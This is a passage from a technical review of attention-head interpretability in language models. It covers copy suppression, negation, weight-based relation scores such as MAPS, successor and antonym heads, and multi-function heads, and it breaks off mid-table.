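GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on all 384 and measured how much each head directly helped or hindered the prediction of the right name on the IOI task. The two heads that stood out most in the QK test were among the three that hindered it most. Two heads picked at random would both be among those three about once in 24,500 tries.

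This is good evidence that the idea applies beyond L10H7, because someone could use the QK test to pick out the two heads from the weights alone and correctly predict what they do on IOI sentences. But the test covers only the attention half of the description, so a head that attended to the predicted word and raised its logit would also pass. The IOI results show that these heads suppress, but those results cover only names. McDougall and colleagues report neither an OV test nor a CSPA score for the two heads, and they don't explain why the third negative head stood out less.

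The result was more mixed in one of Stanford's retrained copies of GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues found a head there that pushed less hard against the right name after they ablated the name movers, much as L10H7 does. With nothing ablated, however, this head attended equally to the right name and to the second mention of the wrong one, whereas a copy suppression head should attend more to the name the model is predicting. Two heads can therefore have similar effects on the output but follow different attention rules.

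The evidence for weaker cases of suppression in Pythia models of up to about 6 billion parameters comes from direct effects, not the weights. The QK test would be especially informative in Pythia because its embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, which removes most of the doubt about whether a query represents the current word or the predicted one.

*Copying Before Suppression* followed one suppressing head through training in each of three Pythia models: L8H9 in the 160-million-parameter model, L12H12 in the 410-million model and L11H0 in the 1-billion model. As discussed earlier, these heads may respond to the repetition itself rather than to their model's predictions.

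### Llama-2

The largest models McDougall and colleagues examined were the 7B and 13B versions of Meta's Llama-2 (2023), which have 1,024 and 1,600 heads respectively. As in their comparison with anti-induction, they measured how much each head directly lowered the logit of a predicted word that was already in the text.

L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model were the clearest cases of copy suppression. Both suppressed copying on web text and on repeated random tokens, but their effects were much smaller than those of heads in the smaller models. Other heads suppressed copying on web text but not on random tokens. This evidence concerns the output of single heads and doesn't show why they attend where they do. McDougall and colleagues say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in these models.

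On the IOI task, direct effects in Llama-2 were even smaller, and the heads no longer divided into those that promoted the right name and those that suppressed it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that larger models do the task differently, perhaps without attending directly back to the right name.

That would explain why there are no name movers, but not why there is no suppression. Copy suppression depends on what the model is predicting, not on how it arrived at the prediction. If Llama-2 already favours "John" before layer 26, and "John" is in the text, then L26H28 should attend to it and lower its logit. Applying the logit lens just before that layer would show whether Llama-2 favours "John" by then. If it does and the head still doesn't respond, the description of L10H7 doesn't fit L26H28.

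### Is the work spread over more heads?

McDougall and colleagues explain the smaller effects by saying that models with more heads distribute each behavior more widely. The number of heads can't fully explain the difference, at least for the IOI task. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, more than Llama-2 7B, yet Gupta and colleagues found that its suppression heads still push clearly against the right answer. Llama-2 also differs from GPT-2 in its training data, its tokens and its separate embedding and unembedding matrices, any of which could matter.

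One way to test the explanation is to add up the suppression from all heads instead of looking only at the strongest. These invented figures show how much a copied word's logit falls in three cases:

| | Strongest head | All heads together |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Large model that spreads the work | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Large model that suppresses less | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The strongest head looks the same in both large models, which differ only in their totals. Because logit scales can differ between models, expressing each total as a share of the copied word's lead over its competitors would be safer.

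Ablating heads in groups would be a useful second check. If suppression is spread across 20 weak heads, removing one should change little, especially since the others may compensate. Removing all 20 should make the model repeat words from the text more often, and should increase repetition more than removing 20 other heads that attend to the same words.

Both tests could still miss suppression that works indirectly. A head might write only a weak signal against a word, and later MLPs might amplify that signal. The head's direct effect would look small even if the model depended on it.

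### Words the model is told not to say

An older study of a different task gives some evidence about how widely suppression is spread across Llama-2. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked the chat version to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade the correct answer, which often made the model answer incorrectly. They divided the 7B model into 1,057 components and ranked them by how much each helped to suppress the forbidden word. About 35 components, 28 of them attention heads, were enough to reproduce the full effect.

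This fits the idea that larger models spread suppression over many heads, but the 28 heads don't all do the same thing. The researchers describe the components as fairly varied and say that many rely on faulty rules of thumb. They exploited one of these in an attack they wrote by hand. The figure of 35 describes a group. The researchers also examined one head, L18H9, individually, but they didn't fully explain any head's attention.

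It's also unclear how much of the effect depends on the word being forbidden rather than just mentioned. An instruction not to say a word has to include the word, and the model already tends to predict that word because it is the correct answer. A copy suppression head would therefore lower the word's logit even if the head didn't respond to the ban itself. Comparing the ban with a prompt that mentions the same word without forbidding it would help to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention.

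*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but only for attention. It compares prompts that tell a model to suppress a concept with prompts that mention the concept directly. Average attention to the concept was slightly lower under the instruction to suppress it, but one head, L14H4, gave it 0.068 more attention, which shows that an average can hide a single head's behavior. The increase doesn't show whether L14H4 suppresses the concept, because a head that promoted the concept could attend in the same way.

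### Answers already given in a list

A model that lists three cities in a country has to avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this when listing cities, songs and films. They kept only the prompts where all three answers were correct. For Llama-3, that left 122 of 168 countries and 261 of 2,077 musical artists.

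Yan and Jia found that the MLPs promote all three answers at every step, including those the model has already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the logits of the earlier answers. To trace this effect, they added up what all the heads in a layer move from the earlier answers to the current position, and applied the unembedding to the sum. In the last layers, attending to an earlier answer lowered that answer's logit.

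This closely matches the three steps of copy suppression. The match extends to the subject of the list, since attention raises the logit of the country's name in the middle layers and lowers it again from about layer 28, although the country was never one of the answers. But these results are averages over whole layers. One strong suppression head per layer would produce the same curve as 32 weak ones, so the study doesn't establish the function of any particular head.

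The MLPs also took part in the suppression. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to the earlier answers, the late MLPs lowered those answers less. Direct measurements on Llama-2 would miss this kind of indirect effect. Yan and Jia measured it in different models, however, so it only suggests a reason for the small effects in Llama-2.

In an appendix, Yan and Jia checked whether single heads specialise in promotion or suppression. For each prompt, they counted a head as promoting if its logit for the subject or any of the three answers was more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, and as suppressing if any of these logits was more than one standard deviation below that average. Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress often, and Yan and Jia concluded that most heads do both.

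The method would produce some of this pattern by itself. If a head's four logits were independent random draws from a normal distribution with the layer's mean and standard deviation, each would pass the upper threshold about 16% of the time, so the head would count as promoting on half of all prompts and as suppressing on half. A head with larger outputs would pass both thresholds more often, which would create a correlation even if its outputs were unrelated to the task. The thresholds are also relative, so a head can count as suppressing a word while raising its logit. A better test would measure whether a head consistently lowers the logits of earlier answers but not new ones.

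### Negation in Gemma 3

A model that can answer "What is the capital of Spain?" should not give the same answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that eight models repeated 37% to 71% of their correct answers when the question was negated. They then examined cases where negation worked, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

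They ranked heads by how much their attention changed when the question was negated, using training examples, and fixed the top five before the main test. On 1,540 held-out pairs of questions, they ran the negated question but gave the five heads the outputs they had produced on the original one. To measure the result, let $g$ be the log-probability of the new answer, such as "Paris", minus that of the original answer, "Madrid". The shift is

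$$\frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{restored}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{original}}}$$

It is 0% if restoring the heads changes nothing and 100% if it brings the gap all the way back to its value on the original question. If the gap were −6 on the original question, 4 on the negated one and 2 after the change, the shift would be 20%. Yoon and colleagues report these averages, with log-probabilities in natural units (nats):

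| What they restored | Change for the original answer | Change for the new answer | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L31H13, only what it moves from words like "Spain" | +0.129 | −0.028 | 0.8% |
| All five heads | +3.438 | −2.336 | 21.4% |
| 256 selected MLP neurons | +4.053 | −2.467 | 24.7% |
| The heads and the neurons | +4.937 | −4.548 | 35.2% |

Random sets of five heads from the same layers shifted the gap by only 2.1%, so the five selected heads clearly matter as a group. But the comparison somewhat favors them, because Yoon and colleagues chose heads whose attention changed a lot between the two questions. A random head may behave almost identically on both, so restoring its output would change little. A stricter control would use heads whose attention changed just as much for an unrelated reason.

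In Gemma 3 4B, with heads selected separately for that model, the shift was 29.5%, compared with 12.0% for random heads. This difference of 17.5 percentage points is similar to the 19.3 points in the 12B model.

The group result is weak evidence of what each head does. Restoring L31H13's contribution multiplied the original answer's probability by only about 1.14. Removing L25H8 entirely raised the original answer's log-probability by 1.468 nats, which multiplies its probability by more than four. Yet according to the logit lens, L25H8 supports answers of the right kind, such as city names, both with and without negation. That doesn't explain why the original answer becomes so much more likely when the head is removed. Some of the effect may pass through later layers, which the logit lens doesn't show.

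L31H13 has the clearest individual role, and it isn't copy suppression. On the original question, it gives 36.3% of its attention to words like "Spain" and supports the answer "Madrid". When negation succeeds, that attention falls to 8.6% and much of the support disappears. "Madrid" doesn't appear in the question, so a copy suppression head would have nothing to attend to. The two kinds of head make opposite predictions:

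| | Copy suppression head | L31H13 under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the relevant word | Rises | Falls |
| Effect of attending to it | Lowers the answer's logit | Raises the answer's logit |
| Expected result of ablating the head's direct effect | Answer becomes more likely | Answer becomes slightly less likely |

Both heads could appear in a list of components that "suppress the original answer", although one subtracts from the answer's logit and the other only stops adding to it.

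The heads also withdraw support when negation fails, but less strongly. In those cases, L31H13's attention to words like "Spain" falls only to 17.2%. When Yoon and colleagues removed everything the selected heads moved from these words, the model still repeated its original answer 94.9% of the time. The heads contribute to successful negation, but strengthening this withdrawal rarely corrects a failure.

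### Suppressing a concept or constructing its opposite

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model could complete a phrase like "a substance that is not a gas is a". It could suppress words related to "gas", or it could construct a representation of "not gas" that promotes words like "solid". They found both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and construction contributed more.

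They first showed that attention in the middle layers matters for negation, since disabling it around layer 14 of Llama-3.1 sharply reduced accuracy. They then applied the logit lens to the attention output of layers 10 to 18 and asked another language model to label the highest- and lowest-scoring words. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted a word that fitted the negated phrase. In more than 30%, at least one layer suppressed a word related to the concept being negated. The suppressed words for "Europe" included "Europeans" and "european".

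These results concern whole attention layers with 32 heads each, so they don't show that any single head suppresses or constructs anything. The percentages are also based on whether a matching word appears, not how strongly the layer promotes or suppresses it. This may favour construction, because a negated phrase usually covers more words. For example, "not in Asia" fits every place on the other continents, while far fewer words are closely related to "Asia".

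Yoon and colleagues' results for Gemma instead suggest suppression. Restoring the heads or the neurons changed the original answer's log-probability more than the new answer's. Doubling the neurons' response to negation lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26 nats and the new answer's by 1.06. But log-probabilities may favour suppression, since an answer that is already unlikely can lose several more nats with almost no effect on the model's output.

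The two studies also used different models and different kinds of questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. To compare suppression and construction fairly, one could restore each layer's attention output in the same model and measure the change in logits for a fixed list of words for each process. Repeating this for individual heads would show whether either process depends on a few heads, as copy suppression does in GPT-2 Small.

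## Reading the functions of many heads from their weights

The OV test for L10H7 used only the diagonal of the head's token table, where the attended token and the output token are the same. Other functions correspond to other entries. For example, if a head raises the logit of "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday", the entry for that pair should be large. One can therefore write a function as a list of token pairs and look them up in the table of every head in a model, without running the model on any text.

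### Successor heads

Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, found that GPT-2 Small relies mainly on two heads to complete "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, then searched other models for heads that map a token to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "one" to "two". They collected tokens from ordered sequences and looked them up in a token table that starts from the first MLP's output, like the one McDougall and colleagues built for L10H7.

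A head's successor score is the share of these tokens for which it favours the successor, and a head that scores above one half is a successor head. Gould, Ong and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

In *Circuits Updates*, Ameisen and Batson (2024) of Anthropic repeated the search in an 18-layer model. For each token, they compared the logits of only the tokens in the ordered sequences and counted how often the successor had the highest logit. The best head scored about 80% and the second best about 60%. The second head's errors were mostly within the right category, such as the wrong day of the week rather than a number. The best head also lowered the logits of earlier tokens in the same sequence, so a head that promotes one token can suppress others as part of the same function.

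A high score doesn't guarantee that the head matters when the model runs. The head might never attend to days or numbers, or its output might be too small to change the prediction. Ameisen and Batson therefore mean-ablated each head in turn on sequences like "1 2 3 4 5". The three heads with the highest scores ranked first, third and fifth by their effect on the successor's logit. The heads ranked second and fourth had low scores, so a search of the weights for direct effects would miss them. They were in much earlier layers, where they may prepare information for the successor heads.

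The successor label describes less of a head's behavior on ordinary text than we would expect from its weights. Gould and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effect of a Pythia successor head on text from The Pile, a large open collection. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, and the head also helped with acronyms, copying and choosing a larger number. On numbered lists, the label held for all 64 prompts they tried. The successor score only uses pairs that fit the proposed function, so a head could score 100% and still mostly do something else.

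### Antonyms and negative eigenvalues

The same method works for pairs that have no order. *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models*, a post that builds on the work on successor heads, uses 54 pairs such as "hot" and "cold". Judging by plots of the tables, 11 of 13 models have heads that map words to their opposites. The best head in Pythia-1B chose the listed opposite for just over 60% of the words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as mapping "loud" to "soft" when the list had "quiet". In two of the four models tested with ablations, removing the highest-scoring head damaged antonym prediction more than removing any other head.

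The largest eigenvalues of these heads nearly always had negative real parts, which complicates the search for suppression heads by eigenvalue. A head that perfectly swapped "hot" and "cold" would have the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, because the head leaves the sum of the two words unchanged and reverses their difference. The diagonal is zero, so neither word lowers its own logit. A head that promotes opposites and suppresses nothing can therefore have a large negative eigenvalue. Some heads, such as L15H3 in Pythia-2.8B, both raise the logit of the opposite and lower that of the attended word.

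### The MAPS relation score

Elhelo and Geva extended the approach from one relation to 20 with MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), which they published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The relations fall into four groups: knowledge, such as country to capital; language, such as verb to past tense; simple algorithms, such as word to first letter; and translation. Elhelo and Geva write each head's token table as

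$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_{VO}$ is the OV circuit and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. Here each row of $M$ belongs to a source token and each column to an output token, so the table is flipped compared with the one for L10H7. In five of their six models, they first pass the embeddings through the first MLP. In the sixth, Llama-3.1 70B, they got better results without this step.

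Let $D_R$ be a list of pairs $(s, t)$ that express a relation $R$, such as (France, Paris), and let $m_s$ be the row of $M$ for the source $s$. The relation score is the share of pairs where the target is among the $k$ highest entries in its row:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\,\right]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. $k$ is 10 for most relations, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. The two copying relations use a stricter $k$ of 1, or 3 in Llama. To score suppression, Elhelo and Geva replace $m_s$ with $-m_s$ to count the pairs where the target is among the $k$ lowest entries.

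The next table works through country to capital for an invented head, with only five output tokens and $k = 2$:

| Source | "Paris" | "Cairo" | "Sofia" | "Santiago" | "river" | Top two | Capital included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | Paris, river | Yes |
| "Egypt" | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | river, Cairo | Yes |
| "Bulgaria" | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Paris, Cairo | No |
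| "Chile" | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.9 | Paris, river | No |

The relation score is 2/4, or 50%. "Egypt" counts although the head raises "river" more than "Cairo", and "Bulgaria" doesn't count although the head raises "Sofia" a little. The suppressive score uses the two lowest entries in each row. Only Chile has its capital among them, so that score is 25%.

Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. This threshold is far above chance but low in absolute terms. After they removed pairs with words that span several tokens, Pythia's list had 32 countries, so a head qualifies if it promotes just five capitals.

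They checked the threshold by replacing each head's OV matrix with random numbers that had a similar mean and spread. In five of the models, no random matrix qualified. In GPT-2 XL, five did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. This rules out chance, but they designed the check to test whether the scores reflect similar embeddings rather than a function of the head, and it tests that less well. A random matrix scrambles the embeddings, so it removes any similarity between "France" and "Paris". A head that roughly copied whatever it attended to would preserve that similarity, and might promote "Paris" when attending to "France" simply because their vectors are close. Running the test with a plain copying matrix would show how many heads could qualify in this way.

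### Comparing the scores with running heads

To see whether the scores describe heads in use, Elhelo and Geva put each source word at the end of a short prompt, such as "This is a document about England". They converted each head's output at that word to logits and checked whether the target was among the top $k$. This gave a second score for every head, which they correlated with the first across all the heads in the model. They did this once with the head's attention restricted to the word itself and once with its normal attention. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

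| Relation | Correlation, attention on the word only | Correlation, normal attention | Highest score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Word to homophone | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

With attention restricted to the word, 16 of the 19 relations had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. This restriction makes the test easier in one respect, because it forces the head to attend only to the word, as the table assumes. The real head and the table then differ mainly in what the earlier layers have added to the word's vector. Normal attention is more realistic. It made little difference for about half of the relations in this model, but reduced the correlation for last letters from 0.67 to 0.36.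 Some drops were larger in other models. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that any head performs the relation. For homophones, such as "steal" and "steel", the correlation was 0.85, but no head promoted more than 8% of the targets. The correlation was high because heads with slightly higher scores from the weights also had slightly higher scores when the model ran.

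### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the heads are necessary. For each relation, they ranked the heads by score and set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". They kept removing heads until the accuracy reached zero, no heads with a score above zero remained, or they reached a limit of 150 (250 in the largest model). For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. The next table shows the accuracy of Pythia 12B on six relations:

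| Relation | Heads removed | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Name copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

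Removing these 75 heads had a large effect on capitals but left the model's accuracy on two unrelated tasks unchanged, at about 0.9. The comparative heads were less specific, since removing them also reduced accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the 15% threshold for capitals, so more than half of the 75 removed heads scored too low to count as capital heads. The experiment shows that the ranking finds heads the task depends on, but not that the task depends on the 31 labelled heads in particular. The random heads could come from any layer, while high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

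The Llama models gave mixed results. In the 8B model, removing 19 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22. But removing 54 heads for English to Spanish didn't reduce accuracy, and neither did removing 154 heads for noun to pronoun in the 70B model. Other heads may have compensated, as in the IOI task, or the models may solve these tasks without the mappings in the table.

None of these tests uses new words, because the pairs that rank the heads also supply the prompts. Elhelo and Geva came closer to a held-out test by using source words that the model splits into several tokens, such as longer country names. These words have no row of their own in $M$. In 53 of 64 comparisons across three models, the scores from single-token words predicted the heads' outputs on the new words about as well as on the old ones, or better. In the other 11, the correlation fell by up to 0.13. This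 is good evidence that a head's mapping extends beyond the listed words, although some correlations were weak for both sets of words. For name copying in Pythia 12B with normal attention, the correlation was 0.38 on the old words and 0.33 on the new ones.

### Suppressive relations

Between 20% and 36% of the heads that passed the threshold for any relation did so for at least one suppressive relation. The next table gives the number of heads that promote the target, followed by the number that suppress it:

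| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 35 / 8 | 9 / 7 | 1 / 2 |
| Name copying | 71 / 23 | 23 / 7 | 14 / 8 |
| Country to capital | 60 / 19 | 31 / 5 | 26 / 10 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 / 11 | 28 / 19 | 25 / 13 |

The clearest cases involve names. One head in Pythia 12B has a suppressive score of 1.00 for name copying, which means that attending to any of the 113 names on the list lowers that name's logit more than any other token's. For ordinary words, no head in the model scores above 0.31.

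The strict rule for copying may explain part of this difference. With $k = 1$, a word counts only if it is the most suppressed token. L10H7 would fail this test on much ordinary text, because it often suppresses another form of the attended word more than the word itself. Names have fewer such forms, so this should happen less often with them. The 19 heads in Pythia 12B that suppress comparatives may reflect the same behavior, because a head that lowers "bigger" after attending to "big" could be suppressing all the related words. This could be tested by checking whether these heads also place "big" itself among their ten lowest outputs.

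The suppressive scores matched the heads' outputs when the models ran about as well as the ordinary scores did. For names in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.99 with attention restricted to the name and 0.95 with normal attention. In Pythia 12B, the corresponding correlations were 0.99 and 0.72. Elhelo and Geva ran the removal test only for heads that promote a relation, so there is no comparable evidence that the models' predictions depend on the suppressive heads.

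A high suppressive score for copying is evidence only for the last step of copy suppression, not for the attention step. In Llama-3.1 70B, the ten heads that suppress capitals suppress "Paris" after attending to "France", so they can't be doing copy suppression in the strict sense when the capital isn't in the text.

### Automatic descriptions

A list of relations can only find functions that someone thought to include. For an open-ended search, Elhelo and Geva chose tokens that each head affects strongly and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe the pattern. They measured the strength of the effect by how much the OV circuit lengthens a token's vector $e_t$:

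$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{VO} \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

Taking the largest entries in $M$ would favour tokens with long vectors, and many of the entries could come from a single row. The two methods select almost entirely different entries. For each head, GPT-4o received the 30 tokens with the highest $\sigma_t$ and the five outputs that the head promotes most for each token. It could also answer that the pattern was unclear.

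GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and lower in the early and final layers. Head L16H11 in Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "years" to "decade". Head L26H2 in GPT-2 XL maps words from science fiction and fantasy to other words from the same fictional world, such as "Jedi" to "lightsaber".

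Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's answers for 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with it about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the remaining cases, or about 17% of all heads, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. It described a pattern for about 62% of heads, so more than a quarter of its descriptions may be of patterns that don't exist. When the students did see a pattern, GPT-4o nearly always reported one too.

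The students saw the same 30 tokens that GPT-4o received, so they judged whether a description fitted the list, not whether it could predict anything else. A stricter test would hide some of the tokens and use the description to guess their outputs. The procedure also lists only the tokens that a head promotes. For L10H7, GPT-4o would receive whatever tokens the head raises and none of the words it suppresses, although Elhelo and Geva note that the method could be extended to suppression.

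### What a token table leaves out

The largest omission is attention. In GPT-2 Small, Elhelo and Geva found 21 name-copying heads besides the three name movers, including six that Wang and colleagues had identified as backups. One of these heads, L8H11, has a relation score of 0.88. It promoted the name in only 23% of cases when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but in 92% when the prompt first gave two examples of a name and its copy. The table correctly predicts what L8H11 writes when it attends to a name, but predicting when it will attend to one requires the QK circuit.

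MAPS also leaves out the constants that a head adds to its values and outputs. Its table starts from isolated tokens, so it misses functions that depend on position or on the meaning of a whole phrase, such as an idiom. It works less well in early layers, perhaps because heads there write information for later layers to use instead of promoting particular words.

Two newer methods replace fixed lists of token pairs with singular value decomposition, which Franco and Crovella applied to QK circuits. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to the OV circuits of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Each term of the decomposition pairs a direction that the head reads with the direction it writes in response. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) decomposes the QK circuit as well. In its account, information passes between two tokens when they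 match a strong pair of QK directions and the source token also matches a strong input direction of the OV circuit. This adds the attention condition that MAPS lacks, but someone still has to interpret the directions.

Current language models can also analyse both circuits. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level models, each with 24 heads. Kundu had removed the embedding and unembedding matrices, so Claude couldn't build a token table. Claude could do calculations on the weights in Python but couldn't run the models. Kundu separately ran the complete models on repeated random text to measure which heads did induction.

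Claude named the measured induction head in all 15 runs by working out how the QK and OV circuits of different heads fit together. In the models trained on Python code and English, it also named heads with very low induction scores. It never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python model because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer. It answered "English" every time when asked what language a model was trained on. In the study that Kundu was replicating, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed exactly the right copying heads in all three models and identified the language each time, though it made only two attempts per model.

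## Heads with more than one function

L10H7 may be unusual. McDougall and colleagues describe it as having one main role across the whole training distribution, but many other heads seem to do several unrelated things. L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B, for example, favoured true answers for some answer types and false answers for others. One can describe such a head with a list of rules, or break it into smaller pieces and describe each one. A longer description nearly always fits the examples it was based on better, so testing on held-out inputs matters even more here than for a single rule.

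### Counting a head's functions

The clearest recent example is an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes this head and presents an Anthropic tool for browsing a head's attention over large amounts of text. Earlier work had found that the head helps measure line length by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviors, and few examples fell outside them.

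Even so, the obvious rule, that the head links the two parts of a year, was slightly wrong. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and nothing in the individual examples suggested an exception. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The rule therefore fails for only 13 of the 1,000 years, 1987 to 1999, but modern text mentions those years often.

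The functions of a second head were harder to count. It helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option, but it also acts in sentiment classification and dialogue. Its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud. In each case, the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general function, but say their hypothesis isn't precise enough to test. The number of functions a head has thus depends partly on how general a description one accepts, and a very general description may predict little.

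A third head shows that a rule can pass a controlled test and still cover only part of what a head does. When a sentence lists five cities and says they are all in one country, the head attends from the country to the city that doesn't belong. It gave the foreign city more attention than any of the other four in 98% of 185 such sentences, compared with 20% by chance. But on ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples have no odd one out, and some aren't about places. Luger and colleagues call the behavior "same-set suppression", though here the head suppresses attention rather than a logit.

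### Features in the output of an attention layer

One response is to stop treating the head as the unit of description. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal vectors from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for each attention layer of GPT-2 Small. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, before the output matrices, into one vector $z$ and approximated it as

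$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i$ is how active the feature is (never negative and usually zero), and $b$ is a constant. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with this approximation kept between 76% and 99% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides compared with setting its output to zero. The researchers sampled 30 features per layer and judged that on average 80% had an understandable meaning, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in several early layers.

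To connect features to heads, they cut each direction into 12 slices, one per head, and calculated each head's share of the total length:

$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Kissane and colleagues then read the ten features with the largest share for every head and estimated that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have several unrelated roles.

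The estimate is rough because it depends on human judgement about what counts as unrelated and on features that belong to a whole layer. It could also be too high. The same researchers found hundreds of features of the form "this token comes next by induction", each for a different token. Someone who saw features for "board" and "love" on one head might count two roles, although both follow from the same induction rule.

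They tested the "board" feature, from a two-layer model, more carefully, checking for both false alarms and misses. The feature should be active at the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard" and then "black". A simple program searched for this pattern, and the feature's stronger activations nearly always matched it. In a million tokens, the program found 68 cases where the pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. In those cases "board" was not a sensible prediction, often because induction favoured another token more strongly.

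### Turning features into rules

An autoencoder shows which features are active, but someone still has to work out when and why. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to get the conditions directly from the weights. They trained a separate autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and used existing features for the head's input. For an output feature that the vector $g$ detects, they calculated two numbers:

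$$\text{value}(k) = g \cdot W_V d_k \qquad\quad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, d_k$$

The value score measures how much attending to input feature $k$ activates the output feature. The attention score measures how much a destination with feature $q$ attends to a source with feature $k$. In the first layer, most input features match particular tokens, so the results are easy to read as patterns in the text. The two scores produce three kinds of rules.

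**Skip-gram rules.** A skip-gram is a pair of tokens with anything in between. One feature of L0H0 is active at "then" when "If" came earlier. "If" has a value score of 0.139, and "then" attends to it with a score of 0.132. Since both are positive, the rule is that "If … then" activates the feature. Other features need a list of skip-grams, such as a feature related to cars that is active for "vehicle … cruise", "vehicles … sober", "truck … seat" and other pairs.

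**Absence rules.** Another L0H0 feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". But "com" attends even more to "twitter", which has a slightly negative value score:

| Source token | Value score | Attention score from "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The actual attention also depends on how active the input features are. Suppose their activity multiplies both attention scores by 50, and ten other tokens have scores of zero. Without "twitter", "com" gives 84% of its attention to "://", and the signal for the output feature is about 0.100. With "twitter", "://" gets only 27% and "twitter" gets 67%, so the signal falls to 0.028. If the feature needs a signal of 0.05 to activate, it switches off. Nearly all of the drop comes from the lost attention to "://", and the rest comes from the negative value score.

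**Counting rules.** A feature of L0H10 tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. A head can count in this way by dividing its attention between the word and the start marker. If the start marker has four times the weight of a single "games", the word's total share rises with each occurrence:

| Occurrences of "games" | Share of attention on "games" |
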